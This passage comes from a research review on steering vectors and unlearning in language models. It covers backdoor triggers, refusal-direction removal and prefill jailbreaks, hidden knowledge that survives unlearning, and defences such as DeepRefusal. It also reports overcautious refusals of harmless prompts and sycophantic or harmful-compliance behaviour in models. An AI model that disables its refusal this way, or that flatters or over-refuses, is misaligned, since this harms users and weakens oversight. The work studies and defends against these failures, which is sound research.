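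The evidence is incomplete even here, because the heads that combine the trigger's tokens may do the same for other phrases, in which case training added only their response to this one phrase. To show that the recogniser is specific to the trigger, researchers would have to disable it and check that the trigger stops working while the model still reads Latin and writes French normally. Removing the shared language heads would be a poor substitute, because Lasnier and colleagues warn that it could damage ordinary abilities. They also leave open whether harmful backdoors take over existing components in the same way or need components of their own.

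## What the explanations imply for steering

Steering adds or removes a direction in a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights, so an engineer can turn it on or off. The explanations for a failure lead to different predictions about which edits should repair it.

In the earlier example with three possible answers, restoring the suppressed signal raised the correct answer's probability from 0.21 to 0.94. Subtracting the direction that favours the leading wrong answer would lower that answer's logit from 1 to 0, but would raise the correct answer's probability only to 0.33, the same as the other two. If an added mechanism caused the failure, subtracting its contribution is enough to return the correct answer's probability to 0.94.

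| Steering edit | Suppression | Added mechanism | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the signal that fell | Repairs the failure | Changes little | Changes little, unless the reused machinery suppresses that signal |
| Subtract the direction that rose | Helps partly, unless that direction is the suppressor | Repairs the failure | Repairs the failure but damages useful behaviour |
| Add that direction to a healthy model | Causes no failure, unless that direction is the suppressor | Reproduces the failure | Reproduces the failure |

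Earlier experiments gave mixed results on these predictions. Resetting the features whose activation fell under peer pressure weakened the wrong answer but did little to restore the correct one. After narrow fine-tuning, lowering a toxic persona and raising the assistant persona each repaired the model. Interpreting these results requires knowing what a steering vector does inside the model.

### How a steering vector reaches the output

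Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced refusal steering through the assistant models Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They added the refusal direction at every token to make the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them answer harmful ones. They then ran each model with and without steering on the same text and, wherever the two runs favoured different next tokens, estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections from the steering layer onwards were enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect, and the other connections recovered almost none of it.

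Suppose an attention head gives the tokens weights a₁ to aₙ, which sum to 1, and writes their states to the output through a matrix W. If an experimenter adds the vector s to every state, the head writes

a₁W(h₁ + s) + … + aₙW(hₙ + s) = (a₁Wh₁ + … + aₙWhₙ) + Ws

Apart from rescaling, the extra term Ws is the same wherever the head attends. Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores, which determine where heads attend, at their values from the unsteered run, and this reduced the effect of steering by an average of only 8.83 per cent. Freezing what the heads copy in the same way reduced it by 64 per cent, and removing just the direct term Ws reduced it by 47 per cent. Removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs also reduced it, by 45 per cent.

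Attention scores play a small role, perhaps partly because steering adds the same vector at every token. This shifts a head's scores for all tokens by similar amounts, and the attention weights depend only on differences between scores.

When Cheng and colleagues translated Ws into the words it favours, those words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never" for heads in Gemma. Steering therefore acts largely as a constant push towards refusal through existing heads. Under peer pressure, by contrast, heads must retrieve the wrong answer from elsewhere in the prompt. Steering can change a model's answer without using the mechanism that caused the failure.

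### Carrying a signal and producing it

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, compared these routes directly in Qwen2.5 7B. They chose a direction v at one layer and measured how far the state h lies along it. They call this value, v·h, the coordinate. They then looked for the earlier connections that produce the coordinate and the later ones that carry a steering edit to the output. The table gives the number of connections in each set, their share of all candidates, and how much of the coordinate or steering effect the set recovered.

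| Connections | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the coordinate | 699 (0.3%), recovering 99% | 14,656 (3.1%), recovering 77% |
| Carry steering to the output | 8,000 (4.1%), recovering 87% | 2,998 (4.3%), recovering 92% |

For refusal, the researchers also ran a restoration test. They took the 3,000 connections that contributed most to the coordinate and gave them values from a run without the refusal direction. This lowered the log-odds of refusing harmful prompts from 4.943 to −9.734. Restoring only the coordinate, at every token of the prompt, brought them back to 4.099. The recovered share was

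(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) ≈ 0.942

or 94.2 per cent. This is the pattern that suppression predicts. However, the researchers had caused this failure themselves, by damaging connections they had chosen for their contribution to the coordinate, so some of the recovery was to be expected. The experiment does not show that a real jailbreak lowers refusal through the same coordinate. It also measured the model's tendency to refuse at the end of the prompt, not in complete answers.

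Steering worked against sycophancy, but the sycophancy direction explained much less of the natural behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu induced sycophancy with an instruction and had another model score the answers. Steering against the direction lowered the average score from 80.2 to 38.7. When they let the edit act only through the 2,998 connections, the score was 39.4, and when they blocked those connections, it was 80.0.

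They then replaced parts of the sycophantic run's internal state with values from a run with the opposite instruction. Replacing only the coordinate removed 29.73 per cent of the model's shift towards the sycophantic answer, replacing everything else removed 48.51 per cent, and replacing the whole state removed 80.80 per cent. Most of the instruction's effect therefore did not depend on the coordinate alone.

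Without steering, the model also used many connections to get from the instruction to the answer. Removing 9,776 connections almost eliminated sycophancy, but keeping only those connections did not preserve it. The researchers had to keep about 100,000 to hold the score near its usual level. An engineer who treated the compact steering path as the source of sycophancy would miss most of the computation that produces it. These results come from one model that was instructed to be sycophantic, and sycophancy may work differently when a model gives in to a user without such an instruction.

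### Why successful steering does not identify the cause

A direction can control a behaviour without being its usual cause. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) selected the sparse autoencoder feature that differed most between sycophantic and independent answers from three Qwen3.5 base models. In the 2B model, adding this feature made 87.7 per cent of the independent answers sycophantic, while subtracting it at the same strength made only 57.4 per cent of the sycophantic answers independent.

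The successful injection fits an added mechanism or reuse, while the partial success of subtraction fits suppression. But injection could also work better than subtraction if the behaviour has several causes, because strengthening one cause can be enough to produce the behaviour, while removing one leaves the others in place. This explanation is plausible because sycophancy had a broad source in the Qwen2.5 experiment.

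Many different vectors can also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why with a linear approximation. For a small edit of strength α along v, the change in the logits is approximately

αJv

where the matrix J describes how the logits respond to changes in the state. If J does not respond to some other vector v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

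J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ steer the model equally well. For example, if J reads only the first entry of a state, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 7) have the same effect. Behaviour alone cannot show which of them, if either, the model uses.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, adding random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and truthfulness barely changed their effect. This is a weak test, since most random directions have little effect on their own. Vectors from two different extraction methods also gave similar results, even when they pointed in quite different directions. Two vectors that hardly affect the model would also give similar results, so the comparison is informative only where both clearly change the answers.

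Cheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence that different steering vectors can act through much the same circuits. They obtained refusal vectors by averaging and by two kinds of training, and the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. But the vectors' circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent or more, and the circuit found for one vector could carry the effect of another.

Failed steering is also hard to interpret. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is less reliable when the activation differences used to compute a vector point in inconsistent directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the states for two behaviours are well separated, but leaves open whether the model uses that separation. If restoring a direction fails, the signal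 may still have been suppressed, and the direction may be a poor estimate of it.

### What else changes when sycophancy falls

In the earlier pruning experiments, removing the weights behind sycophancy also weakened warranted corrections, as the reuse explanation predicts. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* looked for the same trade-off in four open models. If a model answered a question correctly, the user then suggested a wrong answer without giving evidence. If it answered incorrectly, it received a note supporting the correct answer. A good repair would make the model resist the user's unsupported suggestion and still accept the note.

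Training caused larger losses than steering did. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure made it give in 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but also made it correct its mistakes 53.7 points less often when given evidence. Training on both goals together helped, but still failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

The two behaviours also looked similar inside the models. On one dataset, they shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most important neurons, and the directions for giving in and for updating had cosine similarities of about 0.6. Some of this similarity may come from the method. The researchers compared both behaviours with a run that had no second message, so anything the model does when it receives a reply counts towards both.

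The geometry suggests a way to separate them. Let y be the direction for giving in and u the direction for updating, both of length one, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Moving the state one unit against y also moves it 0.6 units against u. Subtracting the shared part gives

y′ = y − (y·u)u

which has length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 and is perpendicular to u. Moving against y′ therefore leaves the state's position along u unchanged.

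The researchers separated both directions in this way and tested 36 steering settings on multiple-choice questions. They counted a setting as selective if the model gave in no more often than before and made better use of evidence, whether the evidence came as a reference note or as the user's own claim. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10. Selective steering is possible, but making the directions perpendicular is usually not enough. Later components may still use both signals together, which fits the reuse account.

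Sycophancy and harmful compliance are less closely linked. Both can please a user, so reducing sycophancy might also strengthen refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu tested this by adding the sycophancy feature while they trained models on sycophantic answers, then removing it. Because the added feature already supplied some of the sycophancy, the weights had less of it to learn. Adding the feature to a finished model has the opposite effect, making its answers more sycophantic.

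In the 35B model, this method reduced sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training on the same examples, but refusals of harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusals fell by 7.1 points. Strong doses of random features sometimes reduced sycophancy in the 35B model as much as the chosen feature did, so that feature may not account for all of the reduction.

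The link was clearer when the harmful request included praise, appeals to trust or other pressure to comply. In the 35B model, ordinary training on sycophantic answers reduced refusals of such requests by 27.7 points, and training with the added feature recovered 26.4 of them. It recovered 14.5 of 25.3 lost points in the 9B model and more than the full loss in the 2B model. Wang, Zou and Wu describe some of these training settings as exploratory, and the added text combined social pressure with direct instructions to comply. The results are still evidence against a single mechanism for pleasing users that controls both behaviours.

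### Reactivating safety behaviour

Models often become less safe when developers train them further for reasoning or medicine. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that the new abilities suppress safety behaviour without erasing it. They tested this on models trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. One based on Llama gave harmful answers to 33 per cent of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test, and one based on Qwen to 45 per cent.

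Safety prompts reduced these rates, which suggests that some safety behaviour remained, but they also lowered the models' accuracy in mathematics. To test whether reasoning suppressed safety, the researchers scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its inputs. They then pruned the weights that ranked in the top 40 per cent for reasoning problems but outside the top 30 per cent for safety examples. This sharply reduced harmful answers, whereas pruning 20 per cent of the weights at random made no difference.

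This result fits suppression, but unlike the targeted pruning, the random control did not protect the weights that mattered for safety. The researchers also chose how much to prune based on how safe the pruned models were on JailbreakBench. A model that has lost much of its reasoning ability may also give fewer harmful answers because it can no longer write them well.

Their repair, SafeReAct, uses the pruned model as a guide. It trains a LoRA addition so that the original model's internal states on harmful requests resemble those of the pruned model. The pruned model also receives a reminder not to produce harmful content. A second term keeps the states on ordinary reasoning problems close to the original ones. At step t of T, the training loss is

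α(1 − t/2T)·L_align + α(t/2T)·L_retain

where L_align measures the distance from the pruned model's states, L_retain measures the distance from the original ones, and α sets the overall strength. Training therefore starts with safety alone and ends with equal weight on both terms.

The table shows the share of harmful answers on JailbreakBench before and after SafeReAct. It also shows accuracy on school mathematics or, for the medical model, on medical exam questions.

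| Model | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% → 0% | 88% → 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% → 1% | 92% → 91% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% → 0% | 93% → 91% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% → 0% | 94% → 94% |
| UltraMedical Llama 8B | 66% → 6% | 77% → 74% |

The models that Li and colleagues checked for needless refusals refused at most 4 per cent of harmless prompts. By comparison, after an earlier method that trains on about 50,000 safe answers, 27 per cent of the R1-distilled Llama's answers were still harmful and its mathematics accuracy fell to 63 per cent.

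In the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Yisen Wang (2025), one of the researchers, describes the safety of such models as masked, not erased. The repair's success is weaker evidence for this than the pruning experiment, because the training target includes the effect of a safety reminder. The model may partly learn to behave as if every harmful request came with one. Li and colleagues also note that the R1-distilled models did not start from safety-trained models. They may have kept the tendency to refuse that some base models have, which the repair then strengthened.

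### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

HARC strengthens the harm and refusal signals, whereas *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) removed the refusal direction during training so that the model would learn to refuse even without its main refusal signal. It also found that in Llama 3 8B, even harmless prompts have values far from zero along that direction, so setting the value to zero can produce abnormal internal states without necessarily stopping refusal.

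*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random during training. It selects each layer with probability p, and each token within a selected layer with the same probability. A state loses the direction only if both its layer and its token are selected, so at p = 0.5 about a quarter of states do. In some training examples, the response also begins with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which the model must learn to abandon.

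DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B from 92.5 to 0.2 per cent, and that of prefill attacks from 86.8 to 0.4 per cent. It protected some other models less well. After DeepRefusal training, Llama 2 7B still gave harmful answers to 36.9 per cent of requests when a newly computed refusal direction was removed. In Mistral 7B, attacks that hide a request in code still succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time.

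The training also lowered Llama 3's score on a conversation test from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, and its mathematics accuracy from 75.4 to 72.4 per cent. More frequent removal also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused, from 20 per cent at p = 0 to 28.5 per cent at p = 0.5 and 49.5 per cent at p = 1.

A model trained this way may come to rely on another single direction, so Coalson and Hong (2026) repeat the process in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They find a direction that controls refusal, remove it while training the model to refuse, then look for the next one. Each round removes all the directions found so far, so the model cannot return to an earlier one. The aim is an OR gate, in the sense described earlier, where any one of several signals is enough for refusal.

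They compared this method with Xie and colleagues' DeepRefusal on five models. These are averages across the models:

| Measure | Before training | DeepRefusal | Repeated removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, over six attacks | 28.4% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts answered | 92.4% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Conversation score, out of 10 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Some individual results were worse than the averages. After repeated removal, one attack still succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time against Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 2 7B answered only 46 per cent of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts.

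When Coalson and Hong also removed all ten directions they had found from the trained Llama 3 8B, harmful answers rose only from 0 to 1 per cent. The same removal raised them to 97 per cent in a version trained with only the newest direction removed in each round. The first model was trained to refuse with these same ten directions removed, so finding a new direction in the finished model would be a harder test. Five of the ten directions were almost inactive on ordinary harmful prompts and jailbreaks. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model may also have learned ways of refusing that no single direction captures.

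Refusal may be easy to steer along a single direction partly because many refusals in the training data begin with the same apology. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a version of OLMo 2 with about 1 billion parameters. When the training refusals had similar openings, the changes from training were concentrated in a few directions, and removing one direction disabled refusal more easily. More varied openings spread the changes out and made refusal harder to remove.

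## What the explanations imply for unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge or a behaviour permanently by changing the model's weights, whereas steering works only while the edit is applied. Developers want to use unlearning to remove private data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge, and it could in principle remove learned failures too.

What an engineer should delete depends on why the model fails. If something suppresses good behaviour, the engineer needs to remove the suppressor. If training added a bad mechanism, deleting that mechanism can work. If the failure comes from reusing a useful mechanism, deleting it also removes a useful ability. An unlearning method may delete its target or only train a suppressor over it, as the wrapper picture of fine-tuning would predict.

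### What unlearning methods change

An unlearning method starts with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and usually a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. The result should match a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model costs too much, so most methods adjust the existing weights.

The oldest family raises the model's loss on the forget set. In the version called gradient difference, the training loss is

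L = −L_forget + λ·L_retain

where λ sets how strongly the method protects other text. Since L_forget has no upper limit, training can keep pushing long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text, and the damage then spreads. A gentler variant trains the model to give every token the same probability on the forget set.

Preference-style methods limit the push. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as a collection of rejected answers. If r is the probability that the model gives such an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, the loss is

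(2/β)·log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant. The pressure to lower the answer's probability is proportional to 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely.

A third family of methods works on internal states. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the states for forget-set text at chosen layers towards a random direction, and keeps the states for retain-set text close to the original ones. For forget-set text, later layers then receive noise instead of useful information.

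All these methods specify outputs or internal states on a set of examples, but not which weights should stop storing the knowledge. Training can therefore make whatever weight changes lower the loss fastest.

### Hidden knowledge behind correct outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to produce perfect outputs is enough for unlearning. They trained a small, 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until their predictions hardly differed and, judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean.

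When the researchers trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual one improved much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Since the outputs matched, the difference in speed must come from something still in the bilingual model's weights.

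Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for what hides the knowledge. They unlearned facts about celebrities in assistants with 3 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families, and scored each neuron's influence on the correct answer before and afterwards:

A = h · ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activity and P is the probability of the answer. Neurons with positive scores support the answer, and those with negative scores oppose it. Deletion should shrink the positive scores. With most of the methods tested, negative scores strengthened more than positive scores weakened, so the model had mainly learned to oppose the answer. With gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers. The opposition appeared mostly in the parts of attention that decide which tokens a head attends to, where it could cut the link between a name and the facts about it.

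Something that training added is doing the suppressing here, though it may not be new neurons. A score of this kind does not distinguish a new suppressor from a counterbalancing component, of the kind found in healthy models, that training strengthened.

Reading the answer from intermediate layers supports the same interpretation. Yang and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong one. If a model had lost the fact, the right answer would be more probable half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, it was more probable only about 20 per cent of the time in layers 18 to 27 of the Llama model. For the rate to fall so far below chance, the model must still carry information about which answer is right.

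The researchers then added a penalty that keeps negative scores from growing, which forces the training to reduce support for the answer instead. With this method, which they call SSIUU, the intermediate layers fell to chance, as they should if the fact had gone. They retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested it on the others. These are the shares it then answered correctly:

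| Unlearning method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss on the forget set | 68.4% | 52.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 27.8% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 23.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 4.8% |

Each question had three options, and the test used only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong. Guessing would therefore score up to 33 per cent, and only scores well above that are clear evidence of surviving knowledge. By this standard, retraining the Llama models on unrelated instructions recovered nothing, although the researchers also count it as a successful attack. In Qwen, the same retraining did recover knowledge after the simplest unlearning method, with a score of 63.6 per cent. SSIUU did less well on a second set of questions, about invented authors. Its score for overlap with the forgotten answers rose from 17.8 to 31.8 after retraining,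 compared with a rise from 19.3 to 45.4 for gradient difference.

### Relearning as a measurement

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses relearning tests of the kind described earlier to sort unlearning results by two properties. Forgetting is catastrophic if the model also loses what it should have kept, and it is reversible if brief retraining restores performance on the forget set. Of the four resulting regimes, developers want the one in which forgetting is irreversible and not catastrophic.

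Their main experiments used Yi-6B, an open base model, with scientific abstracts and computer code as the text to forget. After a single deletion request, the model's accuracy on that text fell moderately and retraining restored most of the loss, so the forgetting was reversible and not catastrophic. A real service would receive many requests, so the researchers also ran 100 in a row. The table gives percentage accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning, and after retraining on the forget set. The large training steps were six times the size of the moderate ones.

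| Method | Training steps | Text to forget | Text to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss | Moderate | 79 → 9 → 80 | 66 → 6 → 65 |
| Raising the loss | Large | 79 → 0 → 2 | 66 → 0 → 2 |
| Random labels | Moderate | 79 → 0 → 81 | 66 → 0 → 65 |
| NPO | Moderate | 79 → 51 → 83 | 66 → 52 → 66 |
| NPO | Large | 79 → 38 → 57 | 66 → 38 → 46 |

Thus, of two models with accuracy near zero, one may be temporarily disabled and the other permanently damaged. NPO did less damage with large steps, as expected of a method whose updates weaken as training proceeds. RMU followed the general pattern. With moderate steps, it lowered accuracy on the text to be forgotten to 22 per cent, and retraining raised it back to 79 per cent.

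Testing an unlearned model only with prompts can wrongly suggest that the knowledge is gone. In one model, accuracy on the forget set had fallen to zero. Rephrased questions, a jailbreak prompt, worked examples and compressing the weights each recovered at most 0.03 per cent, but retraining recovered 78 per cent.

To see what had happened inside the models, Xu and colleagues used four measures of internal drift:

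- PCA similarity compares the direction along which a layer's states vary most before and after unlearning.
- PCA shift measures how far the layer's average state has moved.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs a layer represents as similar, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Fisher information, here computed for each weight separately, shows whether unlearning has changed which weights matter.

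The mean PCA distance measures the shift in one number. Within each layer, it uses the plane of the two directions along which the original model's states vary most. It is the straight-line distance the average state has moved in that plane, averaged over the layers. After 100 requests with moderate steps, Yi-6B had a distance of 11.5, which retraining cut to 1.4. With large steps, the distance was 133, and it was still 105 after retraining. The distance before retraining therefore indicated that the second model would not recover.

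The distance cannot be compared between models, however. Qwen3-14B recovered almost fully from a distance of 40, while a Llama 3 8B assistant with a distance of 1.3 recovered only from 21 to 44 per cent. States are longer in some models than in others, and the measure does not correct for that. It is useful for comparing runs of one model with one method, but a fixed threshold for "deleted" would be meaningless.

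Recovery also depends on the text used for retraining. Xu and colleagues retrained one of the collapsed Yi-6B models on different amounts of three kinds of text, each measured as a share of the forget set's size. These are the resulting accuracies on the forget set:

| Amount of text | Forgotten text | Text to keep | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
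| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text cannot contain the forgotten abstracts, so the recovery in the last column shows that most of the relevant ability had survived, but not that particular memories had. A model with good general English can predict much of an abstract it has never seen, and unlearning had also disabled this model's general language ability. Xu and colleagues compare their models with the original, not with one that never saw the forgotten text, so they cannot tell whether the recovery came from memories of the abstracts or from general language ability. Telling them apart requires a control like Lee and colleagues' English-only model.

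Retraining can also teach a model things it did not know before unlearning. With one version of NPO, unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set only from 78.9 to 77.6 per cent, and retraining then raised it to 83.8. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had improved the model's representations. A simpler explanation is that the model had just received extra training on the text used to test it. Retraining the original model in the same way would show which explanation is right.

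### The case that looked irreversible

In one series of experiments, Xu and colleagues came close to the result developers want. They combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. After 50 requests, Yi-6B's accuracy had fallen from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent on the forget set and from 65.5 to 55.9 per cent on the retain set, the text to keep. Retraining on half as much retain-set text raised forget-set accuracy only to 46.9 per cent. In a run with larger steps, forget-set accuracy fell to 27.8 per cent, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5 per cent. A Qwen model and a Llama model behaved similarly.

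Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" matters because they did not retrain these models on any of the forgotten text. In their main experiments, a tenth of that text was enough to restore most of the performance. Half as much retain-set text is also a weak test, because the collapsed model in the table above was still at 45 per cent after a slightly larger share and later recovered almost completely. The result with unrelated text is more persuasive, since the same relative amount had restored the collapsed model to 66 per cent. But the model also lost 14 points on text that it should have kept, so "not catastrophic" understates the damage.

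### Restoration tests in image classifiers

Retraining changes the model under study, which a restoration test avoids. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied such a test to 12 unlearning methods. Their study concerns image classifiers and not language models. They took a network pretrained on a large image collection, fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes, and made it forget one class, such as birds. With a sparse autoencoder, they then found the features specific to that class and edited each one:

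new value = h_unlearned + α(h_original − h_unlearned)

Both values come from the same picture, one from each model. If the network recognised birds again, the researchers concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

For eight of the 12 methods, the edit raised recognition of the forgotten class above 80 per cent in at least one of the three layers tested, on both image collections. One of the eight was retraining the pretrained network on the other nine classes. This network had never learned the label "bird" during fine-tuning, yet it recognised up to 99.6 per cent of the birds after the edit. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general features of birds that the network had kept from pretraining. Recognition stayed at zero throughout for only one method, which resets some layers and retrains them. For the other three, which weaken weights or retrain part of the network, recognition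 recovered much less than for the eight.

The test is less decisive than its name suggests. With α at 1, the edit would return a feature to its original value, but the researchers set α to 10. A feature that had fallen from 2 to 0.5 would rise to 15.5, far above its original value. The edit also takes the bird signal from the original model, so it shows that the unlearned model's later layers can still use the signal, but not that its earlier layers still produce it. The retrained network never learned the class in fine-tuning, yet it also scored high enough to fail the test, so failing cannot show that an unlearning method left that fine-tuning in place. A score of zero after resetting layers may mean only that the new layers do not use the old features.

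Removal may not even be the right description of the goal. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, also worked with image classifiers, and they prove that a model retrained without the deleted data may need a feature that the original never had. Their example contains an easy shortcut, which always predicts the label, and a harder pattern. The pattern agrees with the label in the retained data and contradicts it in the deleted data. If the deleted group makes up a share ε of the data, they give the pattern a strength of ε in the retained group and 1 − ε in the deleted one. The two contributions then cancel:

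(1 − ε)·ε − ε·(1 − ε) = 0

The original model therefore learns only the shortcut. Without the deleted group, however small it was, the pattern becomes useful, so a retrained model relies on it. Suppressing what the original model learned cannot produce that reliance. In this example, raising the loss on the deleted data can produce it but may take nearly as long as retraining, while training on random labels converges to the wrong mixture of features.

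For real networks, Dolgova and colleagues measured how much of the retrained model's set of features is missing from an unlearned one. Suppose the retrained model has two features, with strengths 3 and 4, and the unlearned model has only the weaker. The discrepancy is 4/√(3² + 4²), or 0.8. They applied eight methods to networks that had to forget a fifth of their training images, then reused the networks' internal states to classify flowers, a task unrelated to the deletion. The retrained model reached 90.3 per cent accuracy and the original 89.7. The unlearned models ranged from 75.5 to 89.7, and accuracy generally fell as the discrepancy grew. Putting the missing features back into one of the weaker models restored most of the lost accuracy, but adding random features did not.

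The original model did almost as well on flowers as the retrained one, so most of the features missing in this task were ones that the network already had and unlearning destroyed. Reuse predicts this damage, because the forgotten images shared features with other images. Several methods damaged those shared features even though accuracy on the usual tests still looked good.

### Routes to real removal

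A model cannot suppress knowledge that it never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove specialised biology, a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version of the method a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents.

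The filtered models knew much less of the target material than an unfiltered model, with no observed loss in other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. Circuit breaking, one of the protections applied after training, scrambles internal states much as RMU does. It failed quickly even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

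Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, but a developer has to decide what to remove before training begins, and has to train again if the list changes. The filters were also imprecise, and the stricter version discarded between 8 and 9 per cent of documents, many more than contained the target material. The filtered models could still answer questions well about a relevant passage when the researchers put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

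Distillation can remove knowledge from an existing model. It trains a new model, the student, to copy the predictions of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability by one of the usual methods, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The student copied the teacher's behavior without acquiring the suppressed ability. With a good teacher, it relearned the ability almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

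To save computing power, the researchers also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_teacher + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the teacher to discard. At α = 0 the student is the teacher, with everything it hides. Raising α made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At the strongest settings, the method matched training on filtered data for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing cost, and it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

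Those results come from small models built for the experiment. In Gemma 2 2B, an existing model, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and computer security knowledge, but scores on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by an average of 4.9 per cent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a related idea, repeatedly blending a model's weights with random ones so that relearning takes longer.

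Distance from the original weights seems to matter in its own right. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned particular training pictures. Accuracy on those pictures rose from about 50 to nearly 100 per cent after further training on the other pictures alone. They could predict a model's resistance to this relearning from the distance between its original and unlearned weights, and from whether performance stays good at every point on a straight line between the two. If it does, further training could move the weights back towards the original without passing through weights that perform poorly. They therefore designed methods that push the weights away from the original during unlearning, and these resisted relearning better than earlier methods.

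Unlearning cannot aim only to move a model far from its original state, because the model can lose all its abilities in the process, as Yi-6B did. The methods that worked best in language models either kept the model from ever storing the knowledge or rebuilt its weights while checking that the wanted abilities returned. Both kinds of method use a large share of the compute needed for a full training run.

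### Unlearning knowledge and unlearning a behaviour

Most of this evidence is about facts. A rare fact comes from a small part of the training data, and a model that lacks it has to relearn it from some source. A behaviour such as flattery or compliance doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can rebuild it from abilities already in constant use.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, to explain why their results conflict with earlier ones. Two groups had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and both found that the resulting models, once trained for safety, were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. One suggested reason is that a model must know what harmful text looks like to avoid it. Their proposal remains a hypothesis, since no experiment has filtered both knowledge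 and propensities from the same model and compared the results.

Relearning also reveals less about behaviours than about facts. If a model answers a question about a celebrity correctly after training on other celebrities, it must have kept the fact. But a model that starts giving harmful answers again after a few examples may have kept the old mechanism or assembled a new one from general skills. The partial recovery of harmful answers after pruning fits either account. Comparing the model with one that never had the behaviour is therefore even more important than it is for a fact.

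The failures described so far differ in what deletion could achieve:

| Case | Best-supported explanation | What deletion would do |
|---|---|---|
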